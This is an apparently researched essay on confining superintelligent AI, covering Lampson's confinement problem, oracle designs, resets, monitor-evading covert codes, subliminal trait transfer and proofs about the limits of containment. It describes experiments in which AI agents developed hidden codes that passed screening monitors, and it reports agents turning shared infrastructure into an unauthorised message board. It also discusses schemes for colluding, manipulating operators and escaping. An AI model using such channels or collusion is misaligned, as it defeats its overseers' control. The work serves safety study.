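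Masking can fail for ordinary programs as well. Schroeder de Witt imagines a bill from an old proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run, so the customer can tell only whether the amount is roughly plausible. The only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, which is the channel's capacity times the number of messages. If any amount from $75 to $85 looks plausible, each bill can carry about ten bits, and a year of monthly bills can carry about 120. A program can hide more in its output when the customer knows less about what the right output looks like, and people consult a superintelligence about the things they know least about.

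Some of the inputs to an AI's answer can still be masked in Lampson's way. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and separate software picks among them using random-looking numbers, all generated from one starting number called the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that a sender can hide a message in the seed, because a receiver can recover the seed from the text. A customer can close this channel by supplying the seed, if they can be sure that the software uses it, but the model can still send signals through the probabilities it assigns.

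### Bad service without evidence

Lampson set aside the problem of a service that does not perform as advertised, but much of the AI problem is of this kind. Vinge's prisoner gives advice that has a hidden effect. A malicious AI in Yampolskiy's example names the wrong cancer cure. Neither has to leak information, so a perfect solution to Lampson's confinement problem would not stop them.

Lampson worried less about bad service because wrong outputs give the customer evidence for a claim. This assumes that the customer discovers the error and that someone else can pay for it. A firm that underpays its tax will probably hear from the tax authority, and can then pursue the company that sold it the program. No comparable authority checks an AI's advice on which line of research to follow, and if the research fails, bad luck is as plausible an explanation as malice. If the operators own the AI,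 they also have nobody to claim from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a risk in programming an oracle to give whatever answer is most likely to prove correct. If the oracle has enough freedom in its phrasing, it may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. Asked which bank will fail next, for example, it could name a sound one. Depositors would then withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, and anyone who later checked the forecast would find it accurate.

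The "counterfactual oracle" in Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, has no motive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future if nobody read it. This suits warnings, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The safety argument requires each question to be a separate task, so that the oracle gains nothing from influencing later ones. It also requires precautions with several oracles, because one might otherwise predict the effects of another's published answer.

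An oracle can give bad advice without malice if its designers want good service but specify its goal badly. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of an oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible as fast as possible. It might manipulate people into asking easy questions. Another oracle might slant its answers to obtain more computing power because it expects the extra power to make its later answers more accurate.

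Operators can try to create the missing evidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal to mix in test questions whose answers people already know. Suppose one question in ten is a test and the AI cannot tell which. An AI that lies 20 times has a 12% chance of never lying on a test, compared with 90% for an AI that lies once. Tests therefore work against habitual lying but do little against an AI that saves its lie for the question that matters most.

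Another proposal is to give several different AIs the same problem and compare their answers. Disagreement would suggest that one of them is wrong or lying, but agreement is reassuring only if they have not co-ordinated.

People may also stop checking a system's advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a concern about APACHE, a program that advised doctors. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might start to act on its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. Once every doctor followed the program, no patients would receive a different treatment, so nobody could compare the results.

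### What resetting achieves

Restoring an AI from a saved copy after every question applies Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless. *The AGI Containment Problem* likewise calls for a container to provide a secure reset, with no information persisting from one test to the next.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that forgetting can destroy a hidden code. Pairs of AI agents played a repeated game. In each round, one agent saw which of four connections in a simulated security incident was malicious, and wrote a summary of a public report that did not contain this information. The other agent read the summary and chose a connection to block. The instructions forbade the sender to disclose the secret, and a third AI screened every message. After each round, both players learned whether the choice was correct.

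Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started with no shared code. After 60 rounds, the receiver chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the screening AI approved every final message. Given the same messages, a receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds chose correctly 26.2% of the time. The game rewarded the pairs for sharing the secret, so the result shows that they can build a code but is little evidence of how often agents would try to.

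A partial reset would not have helped much. With only the latest eight rounds in memory, the receiver still chose correctly 95.6% of the time.

Even a complete reset does not erase what the AI learned in training. In another experiment, Dineen and colleagues asked senders and receivers separately to match four values to four descriptions of the weather. Both favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A new receiver could therefore read every value correctly before playing any rounds, as long as the sender used that order.

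An AI can also leave notes to itself in its answers. Suppose operators reset it every evening but ask it each morning to improve the software it wrote the day before. It can encode notes in the names and layout it chooses for the software. The restored copy does not have to remember how the notes were encoded, because it thinks in the same way and can ask itself how it would have encoded them. Operators can prevent this by never showing the AI its earlier work, but then they cannot use it for any project that takes longer than one session.

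Some plans also require no memory. An AI might answer honestly until someone asks it to design the controls for a power grid, and then include a flaw. It would only have to recognise the request. It could likewise infer from a question about its container that it was confined, no matter how many times the operators had erased that conclusion.

Resetting also requires people to remain willing to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Good's warning that a superhuman machine might find ways to prevent a reset, including social manipulation. They add that if people came to rely on an AI, it might become impossible to reset.

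### A program that looks for channels

Lampson set out to confine an arbitrary program, so a guarantee that met his definition would also cover a superintelligence, which cannot send a signal through a channel that does not exist. The program's intelligence matters because real systems have no such guarantee, and their designers may have missed a channel that a more intelligent program could find.

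If the designers of a confinement system miss a channel, a fixed program can exploit it only if the program's author knew about it in advance. An AI can search for the channel while running on the machine that confines it. *The AGI Containment Problem* considers an AI that looks for flaws its container's designers missed. The agents in Dineen and colleagues' game did something similar on a small scale, working out a code without being given one or shown an example.

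Testing a defence against an existing code can make it look much better than it will be against an agent that can adapt. When a separate AI reworded the final messages of pairs that had already developed a code, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But in three new games with rewording from the first round, the pairs found ways of signalling that survived it, and finished with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Three games are too few for a precise estimate.

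Not every model could do this. The receiver paired with Luna, another OpenAI model, performed near chance, and the screening AI rejected nearly all the final messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Operators can also use capable AIs to search for channels before the confined AI does. Schroeder de Witt doubts that this restores the balance, because better monitoring mostly reduces how much leaks, while a more capable sender does more harm with each bit that still gets out. This objection is weaker when the search finds a channel that engineers can remove entirely.

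### Where the problem is still Lampson's

Some problems in AI security closely match the 1973 problem, because they also involve secret data, an untrusted program and someone outside who can use what gets out. One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model outside its container. Because a large model's weights amount to trillions of bits, a limit on channel capacity protects them much better than it protects a password.

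Schroeder de Witt explains that such limits prevent harm when the sender does not choose strategically what to leak, or when the sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact. Otherwise, the limit has to be smaller than the most harmful piece of information available. A limit low enough to protect the weights may still let out whether a particular person has a particular disease, which takes one bit.

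Lampson's tools also suit an AI agent that handles a user's private data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every computation step passes the labels on. Garby and Gordon proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those in which the AI writes new code, and a computer checked the proofs of security theorems about the software that runs the agents. The noninterference theorem allows for randomness in a model's output but does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes, the kind of leak Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. This protection does not depend on how intelligent the model is, because the surrounding software tracks the labels.

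When AIs collude, each has an accomplice, as Lampson's program did. According to Dineen and colleagues, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board during a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Agents can also hide channels in ordinary messages. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main obstacle to this is now agreeing on a method without prior contact. Keeping agents' files and histories separate makes such agreement harder and makes comparing their answers a better test.

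Information can pass between models even without deliberate signalling. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student acquired the same trait. Broadly harmful behaviour passed between models in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning.

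The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike. Like the owner in Lampson's note, the student could receive what other readers could not, in its case because it was built like the teacher. Abilities can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

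A teacher model can pass some preferences to a student even when their base models differ. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small language models on preferences for animals. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up favouring the chosen animal more than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figure was 19%, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between models with different architectures.

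Reading the data might not reveal such a signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so that no number depended on those around it. The random numbers still passed on 40–92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in the OLMo models.

Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues considered traits like a favourite animal simplistic, and did not know how the data carried them. The finding still matters for memorylessness, because if developers erase an AI's memory after every question but train its successor on its answers, some of its traits may survive in the successor. Starting the successor from an unrelated base model would make this much less likely, but developers would lose the easiest way to build on the old AI.

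## How much a confined AI can safely tell us

Operators who question a confined AI want its answers to affect what they do. They can limit that effect by restricting what the AI may say, but each restriction also limits what they can learn.

### Counting the bits in an answer

An AI that must pick one of m permitted answers can convey at most log₂ m bits by its choice. These bits add up across questions, so twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ different messages, or about a million.

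The information in prose is harder to measure, because most strings of letters are not sentences. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and in 1951 he used their success rate to estimate that printed English carries about one bit of information per character. The figure is low because earlier letters make most later ones predictable.

| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Bits |
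|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from a list of a million | 10⁶ | about 20 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 2²⁰ | 20 |
| A 3,000-character page of ordinary English | about 10⁹⁰³ | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 letters and spaces in any order | about 10⁴²⁹⁴ | about 14,300 |

These limits assume that an answer goes straight to a person, but the software that displays the answer may act on it first. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list flaws in the text-display program xterm that let certain sequences of characters run commands on the reader's computer.

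### Capacity, value and harm

Capacity measures how much information the AI can choose to put into an answer, not how valuable the answer is to the person who asked or how much harm it could do. A one-bit answer can decide which football team kicks off, or it can start a war if a government has asked whether a radar signal is an incoming missile.

An answer can be far more useful than its capacity in bits suggests. Suppose a mathematician asks for the prime factors, in order of size, of a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Only one answer is correct, and a simple program can check it and discard anything else. The AI can only supply the right factors or fail to, so its choice carries one bit. But the mathematician learns a prime of about 300 digits, which takes roughly 1,000 bits to write down. If the number protects a bank's encrypted messages, anyone who has the factors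 can read them. The harm comes from the question, since the AI could not choose a different answer.

Harm can also build up over a series of answers that are each harmless, as when an AI steers a research programme through twenty yes-or-no decisions that could go either way. Operators therefore need to limit the bits the AI can send over a whole project as well as in each answer. If they need only a total, a program can count the yes answers and show them only the count. For twenty answers, the count has 21 possible values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits instead of 20. Operators could learn from it what share of twenty designs is likely to fail, but not which one to build.

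The containment slides give rules of thumb that do not depend on counting. Information is safer the less directly the AI controls it, and an output is safer if the AI produced it for a known purpose other than persuasion. Publishing an answer is much riskier than showing it to developers.

### Limiting the list of answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed ways to control an oracle, both by placing barriers around it and by shaping its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

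In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a simple model of the danger. They assumed that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's escape, that the oracle could identify it, and that escaping would earn the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises reward will always choose such an output. Its designers can either remove such outputs or prevent escape from increasing its reward.

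Their low-bandwidth oracle takes the output away. It must choose from a list of answers that the designers believe to be safe, and it earns a reward that depends on what happens next. For example, if it has to name the company whose shares will do best over the coming week, its reward could be

R = (m − r)/(m − 1),

where m is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's final rank. With 100 companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the second best earns about 0.99 and naming the worst earns 0.

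The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are individually safe. Two oracles could also do this together. Suppose the designers believe that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they want one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, the two halves could form a dangerous message that frees both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rorke propose checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before asking the second. This works only when people can check half an answer by itself.

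The designers also need to know how short a dangerous message can be, and Armstrong and O'Rorke gave no method for finding out. A list of longer answers is safe only if somebody can vet it. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) described funders who want to support the best of a million projects on AI safety. The oracle names one, and the funders support it along with another chosen at random. After a year, the oracle earns a reward if they judge its choice to be the better one. The oracle's answer carries only about 20 bits, but nobody could check a million projects for hidden dangers. If one of them would be disastrous, a random choice would almost certainly avoid it, but an oracle with the wrong goal could choose it.

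People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, so its forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rorke advised asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, stops escape from paying. The system hides a small random fraction of the oracle's answers from everyone, and only these hidden answers can earn a reward. Let F be the quantity that people want to predict and o the oracle's answer. The reward is

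R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that encourages honest forecasts, such as −(F − o)². When the system hides an answer, an automatic process waits for the outcome and calculates the score. When people are going to read the answer, the oracle shuts down first with a reward of zero. Persuading the reader earns it nothing, so its best policy is to predict the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer.

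Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The only published forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

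Heitzig (2026) objected in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because people who ask a question know they will read the answer. The objection is weaker for warnings about what will happen if people do nothing.

The alternative is to score forecasts that people have read, but this brings back the oracle's incentive to influence events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an oracle seeking long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Heitzig imagines a founder whose start-up has a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, an 80% chance if it announces 80%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. All three forecasts would be accurate. Under squared-error scoring, a forecast p that matches the actual probability has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is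 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. An oracle minimising its penalty would therefore announce 10% or 90%, and its choice would determine whether the company will probably fail or probably succeed.

Better scoring rules solve part of this problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that rules that normally encourage honesty can reward manipulation when forecasts affect events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoid this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes-or-no events that limit how far the best-scoring forecast can be from one that comes true. But when several forecasts would come true, as in the founder's case, something still has to determine which one is given.

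Heitzig's solution stops an honest oracle from choosing which forecast to give, though the forecast still influences people. The oracle reports a range of values, and a fixed rule selects the smallest range that stays correct however its readers narrow it down. In the company example, suppose investors' reaction to a range falls somewhere between their reactions to its lowest and highest figures. The rule then gives the range from 6, the profit if nobody hears a forecast, to 10.5, the forecast that would fulfil itself. A dishonest oracle could still change the range by misreporting how people would react.

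Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the counterfactual design works with a program trained to predict a sequence as well as with an AI that pursues rewards. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design as ordinary training on examples with known answers, except that a random draw, made after the oracle has answered, decides which questions become training examples.

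Dai disputed Armstrong and O'Rorke's claim that their designs were both safe and useful. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than a high score on the current question. The oracle might also behave badly while adjusting to situations unlike those it had learned from. Or it might start giving answers that suited a hostile AI because it expected that AI to take over the scoring.

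Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's entries, for example, had it predict the best posts on a research forum. People would still have to do the work whenever the system hid an answer, but they could skip it the rest of the time.

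Long answers of this kind can be dangerous even if the oracle has no bad motives. One entrant proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message that its users would write to their past selves after a week without its answer. The entrant then pointed out that a hostile AI might appear during that week and write the message itself. The oracle would accurately predict that message and deliver it to people in a world where the hostile AI did not yet exist. A short answer leaves less room for such a message, but also less room for useful work.

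### A room whose door ends the game

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed letting an AI talk freely to an operator in a sealed room. The operator reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the session before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining time. The AI chooses its actions to maximise its reward for the current session only. That reward is fixed before the operator can do anything outside, so the AI gains nothing by persuading the operator to release it or act on its behalf.

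This argument holds only if the AI understands its situation correctly, and the AI has to learn from experience how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. Both theories fit the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second theory, the AI could benefit by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changed the stored number.

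Cohen and colleagues therefore made the AI favour theories that need little memory to work out what happens during a session. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a theory that needs ten more units starts out 1,024 times less likely. They hope that a theory in which rewards depend on the outside world will need extra memory to keep track of that world.

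The safety result depends on two assumptions:

- The true description of the environment is among the theories that the AI considers. To make sure of this, the AI has to consider so many theories, including simulations of the whole world, that nobody could build it.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory in which the AI's actions affect its reward by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true one.

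Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues proved that the AI will eventually use only harmless theories, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof does not establish how long this takes. Their intuition is that the AI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. As evidence for the memory assumption, they cite a public leaderboard on which the more successful programs used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but does not test whether a theory about tampering would need more memory than the true one.

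Even an AI with no goals outside the room may give wrong answers. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only when the operator can recognize a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and return with better questions. People could, for example, ask the AI for the best argument against its previous proposal. This approach is reasonable for a research plan but less so for a bridge or a medicine, where people may discover the mistake only after it has hurt someone.

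Cohen later contributed to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes applying the precaution during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues contrast this approach with earlier work on containing a finished superintelligence. They would train a system to estimate the probability that statements are true, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. The system would treat most of its training text as a record of who claimed what, so it would learn to explain a person's stated goals rather than imitate them. They proved that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that include dangerous predictors being rare to begin with. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or the misuse of accurate answers, and they have not yet written the program that would label the text.

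### Answers that people can check

When people can check an answer, they need not trust the AI that gave it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its checker verifies that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. By 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs of major theorems. A reader can rely on the checker to confirm that such a theorem follows from the axioms, but still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

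The checker accepts any valid proof, and there are usually many, so an AI that can choose among them can use the choice to send a message. If a proof contains 50 intermediate results that could appear in any order, the order alone can carry 214 bits (log₂ 50!). A program could remove this capacity by sorting the results and giving everything standard names, but the AI could still send information through its choice of proof method.

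Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, discussed this problem using an imaginary genie that wants to destroy civilisation. A valid proof from the genie might contain a threat or a trick. Christiano's first safeguard was a filter that checks the proof and tells people only whether it is valid, always after the same delay. The genie can then send at most one bit, and cannot make the filter approve a false proof.

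One bit is enough when people want only the result. Suppose engineers want to know whether a program they wrote meets their precise specification. If the AI supplies a proof and the checker approves it, the engineers can use the program without reading anything the AI wrote. This could be very valuable, since the proof that seL4 matches its specification took years of human work. The checker must withstand hostile input, but it can be a small program that people verify separately.

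The same filter would disappoint most mathematicians, who have to read a proof to learn from it. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a major proof usually reveals deeper and more general structures. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem brought great progress on another conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

Christiano tried to recover the whole proof without letting the genie choose it. People would ask one genie after another whether it could find a proof of length 1, then 2, and so on. Once one succeeded, they would ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1, and continue until they had every digit. They would destroy any genie that failed to produce a requested proof and free any that succeeded. If every genie did its best, the result would be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they could find, not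 one that a genie had selected.

The scheme fails if the genies co-operate. A genie that could supply a short proof might claim to have found none, so that the search moves on to a longer proof with room for a message. Christiano had assumed that no genie would sacrifice itself for this. Commenters replied that the genies could predict one another's reasoning and co-ordinate without communicating, and that one might accept punishment if it expected an escaped AI to reward it later. Christiano added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

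### When leakproof means useless

Chalmers's argument that a leakproof world would be pointless is correct if "leakproof" means that people outside learn nothing, but too strong if it means that the AI cannot choose what they learn. The mathematician's factors and the engineers' verified program are useful even though the AI can choose only whether to help. In both cases, people specify exactly what counts as a right answer, and a program can check whether the AI has given one. Simple searches among options that people have already found safe come close to this standard, because a wrong choice wastes little time.

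The trade-off is much worse for explanations, strategies and advice. A government that asks how to end a war cannot write a program that recognises a good answer, and thousands of plans might look equally sensible. If it asks the AI only to choose between two plans of its own, it loses the new ideas it wanted from a superintelligence. If it asks for a written plan, the AI can choose any of those thousands, and the government will learn the effects of that choice only by acting on it.

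## Whether containment is provably impossible

A one-bit channel or a proof checker protects people only if the AI has no other way out of its container. Several writers argue that no container can meet this condition, but they use "impossible" in different ways. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky added that he had always meant the second when he called something impossible.

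People make three different claims about confinement under this one word:

- No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is safe to run. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, mean this, and they have a mathematical proof.
- No affordable system closes every channel. Lipner, and Saltzer and Schroeder, suspected this because of what they knew about shared machines. Schroeder de Witt attributes a similar suspicion to Lampson.
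- No human guard can resist a sufficiently clever message. Yudkowsky argued this from his games, and Chalmers from a premise about how well an AI++ would understand people.

Proving one claim about containment does not prove the others. A disconnected cable keeps a program off the internet even if nobody can tell what the program would do there. An AI that provably cannot break its container's software may still persuade someone to let it out.

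Yampolskiy wanted to settle mathematically whether people can control AI in general, not just confine it. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concluded that people can hope for safer AI but not for AI that is 100% safe. He accepted that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

### The halting problem

A program that adds up a column of salaries stops at the end of the column, while one that counts upwards in search of the largest whole number runs forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish on a given input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

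Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so the procedure cannot exist.

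The proof rules out a single procedure that works for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any attempt at one fails on infinitely many programs. Such a procedure may still give correct answers for many others.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence:

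1. Containing a superintelligence means stopping it from acting whenever its action would harm people, and letting it act otherwise.
2. This requires a harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program and input and correctly decides, in a finite time, whether running them would harm anyone.
3. Take any computation at all. Write a new program that first runs this computation in isolation and then, if the computation finishes, does something harmful.
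4. The new program harms people if and only if the computation halts.
5. A harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve that problem, so there is no harm-checker.
6. A superintelligence can run any program, and its input is the state of the world, which may be arbitrarily complex. Checking it is therefore as hard as checking every program.
7. No procedure can contain a superintelligence.

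*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program as harmless.

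The proof that no harm-checker exists is sound, but the conclusion about superintelligence depends on a definition of containment that requires the container to allow every harmless action. By that definition, locking an AI's computer in a vault does not contain the AI, because the vault also blocks harmless actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the AI is already perfectly confined while experts test it, and ask whether the experts could verify that it is safe to release. Despite the paper's title, its theorem is therefore about deciding when to release an AI, not about whether confinement works.

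### Cautious filters and particular systems

The theorem does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a filter's only mistakes are to reject harmless programs. Pérez-Acle cites the Linux checker that lets small programs run inside the kernel only if it can prove them safe. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that, at best, people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but they did not discuss limiting the errors to rejections of harmless programs.

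Security engineers have worked under similar limits for decades. Antivirus software is useful even though no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a computer virus. Franco and Gershenson (2026) cite Cohen's proof of this result in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*.

The theorem also does not rule out a proof about one particular system. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The response argues that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. The response adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

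Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that formal verification works only on highly restricted programs and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what makes an AI useful, and their theorem does not support it.

Franco and Gershenson give a better answer to CSER. They model a current AI agent as a fixed language model that can run programs on a computer. One such agent runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. They proved that, for some choices of the harmless program, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the agent will run the dangerous one. The problem therefore arises even for a single agent if it can run arbitrary code, as many current agents can. Limiting the agent to approved tools does not help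 if one of them is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can give it the dangerous program as data.

CSER's point still holds for one agent and one input, because whether that agent is safe on that input has a definite answer, which somebody may be able to prove. Franco and Gershenson show that any method that never certifies a dangerous agent will also fail to certify some harmless ones, including one that only ever repeats the same harmless request.

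An example in the 2021 paper has since become evidence for CSER's position. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", the machines that write the most symbols before halting among all those with a given number of internal states. At the time, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each five-state machine halts and checked the proof by computer. People had therefore found a procedure that works for all machines of this size, even though no single procedure works for machines of every size.

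### Blocking without predicting

Lampson's rules do not require anyone to predict what a program will do. Suppose the harmful step in the program built by Alfonseca and colleagues is to send a message over the network. On a computer with no network connection, the program cannot send it even if the earlier computation halts, so the operators do not need to know whether it will halt.

Haider argues that containment is impossible because complete control, which includes full predictability, is unattainable. But Lampson's customer can confine an unpredictable program.

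Leaks are harder to confirm than forbidden acts, which people can confirm by watching the program. Pérez-Acle considers programs that publish a report after seeing one of two secrets, and counts a program as safe if the report is the same for both. Pérez-Acle proved that no method based on checkable evidence can confirm all the programs that leak, or all those that do not. The proof assumes an observer who ignores timing and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow. Lampson's purchase order avoids the problem because the bill is the same whatever the program does.

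*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of such a guarantee for PocketFlow, a small program that carries out a language model's requests. The proof shows that PocketFlow reads only files in an assigned folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. It assumes nothing about the model and covers every request that PocketFlow's interface can express, so a more capable model cannot defeat the guarantee with cleverer requests.

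The guarantee depends on every outside effect passing through that interface. It does not cover timing, side channels, or faults in the operating system or hardware. It would also offer little protection if the interface let the AI run any command.

Even a checked proof can fail to establish the property it was meant to prove. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications. In one test, the model left blank a record that a safety rule was supposed to govern, so the rule held only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification passed all three of their quality checks.

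Other recent guarantees also assume isolation. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for AI agents, offers three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves. They assume that the monitored channels are the agent's only ones, that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy, and that the company supplying the model is not helping an attacker. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise assumes that an agent can affect a system only through requests that a gatekeeping program selects, and suggests running the agent in a sandbox to achieve this. Such guarantees avoid the need to predict what a program will do, which is impossible in general, but they still depend on whether the designers have found every channel, a question Lampson left open.

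None of this protects the person reading the output, and Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude manipulation and deception. Franco and Gershenson suggest that it is impossible to check whether a chatbot's words will lead someone to do harm, for the same mathematical reason as before, with the reader as the interpreter. If the comparison is right, no filter can sort every message correctly. That would not imply that some message would sway every reader, or rule out a cautious filter that passes only a yes or a no.

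### Finite machines

The halting problem concerns programs that may use unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. To find out whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour, people can run it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than this. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives in time is wrong.

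Limiting a program's memory makes it possible in theory to determine whether it will ever perform a forbidden act, but this doesn't help much in practice. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it either performs the act within that many steps or never does. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

Franco and Gershenson reached a similar result for agents with limited memory and limited tools. A tester who can only run the agent may have to observe every possible state of its memory before ruling out danger. A memory with 12 entries and ten possible values for each has a trillion states. Even if the tester can read the agent's code, no method is always fast unless every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved quickly, which nobody has proved.

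These are worst cases, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose behaviour he could establish, watching each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But a superintelligence looking for a way out is more like a program written to defeat the test than a random one.

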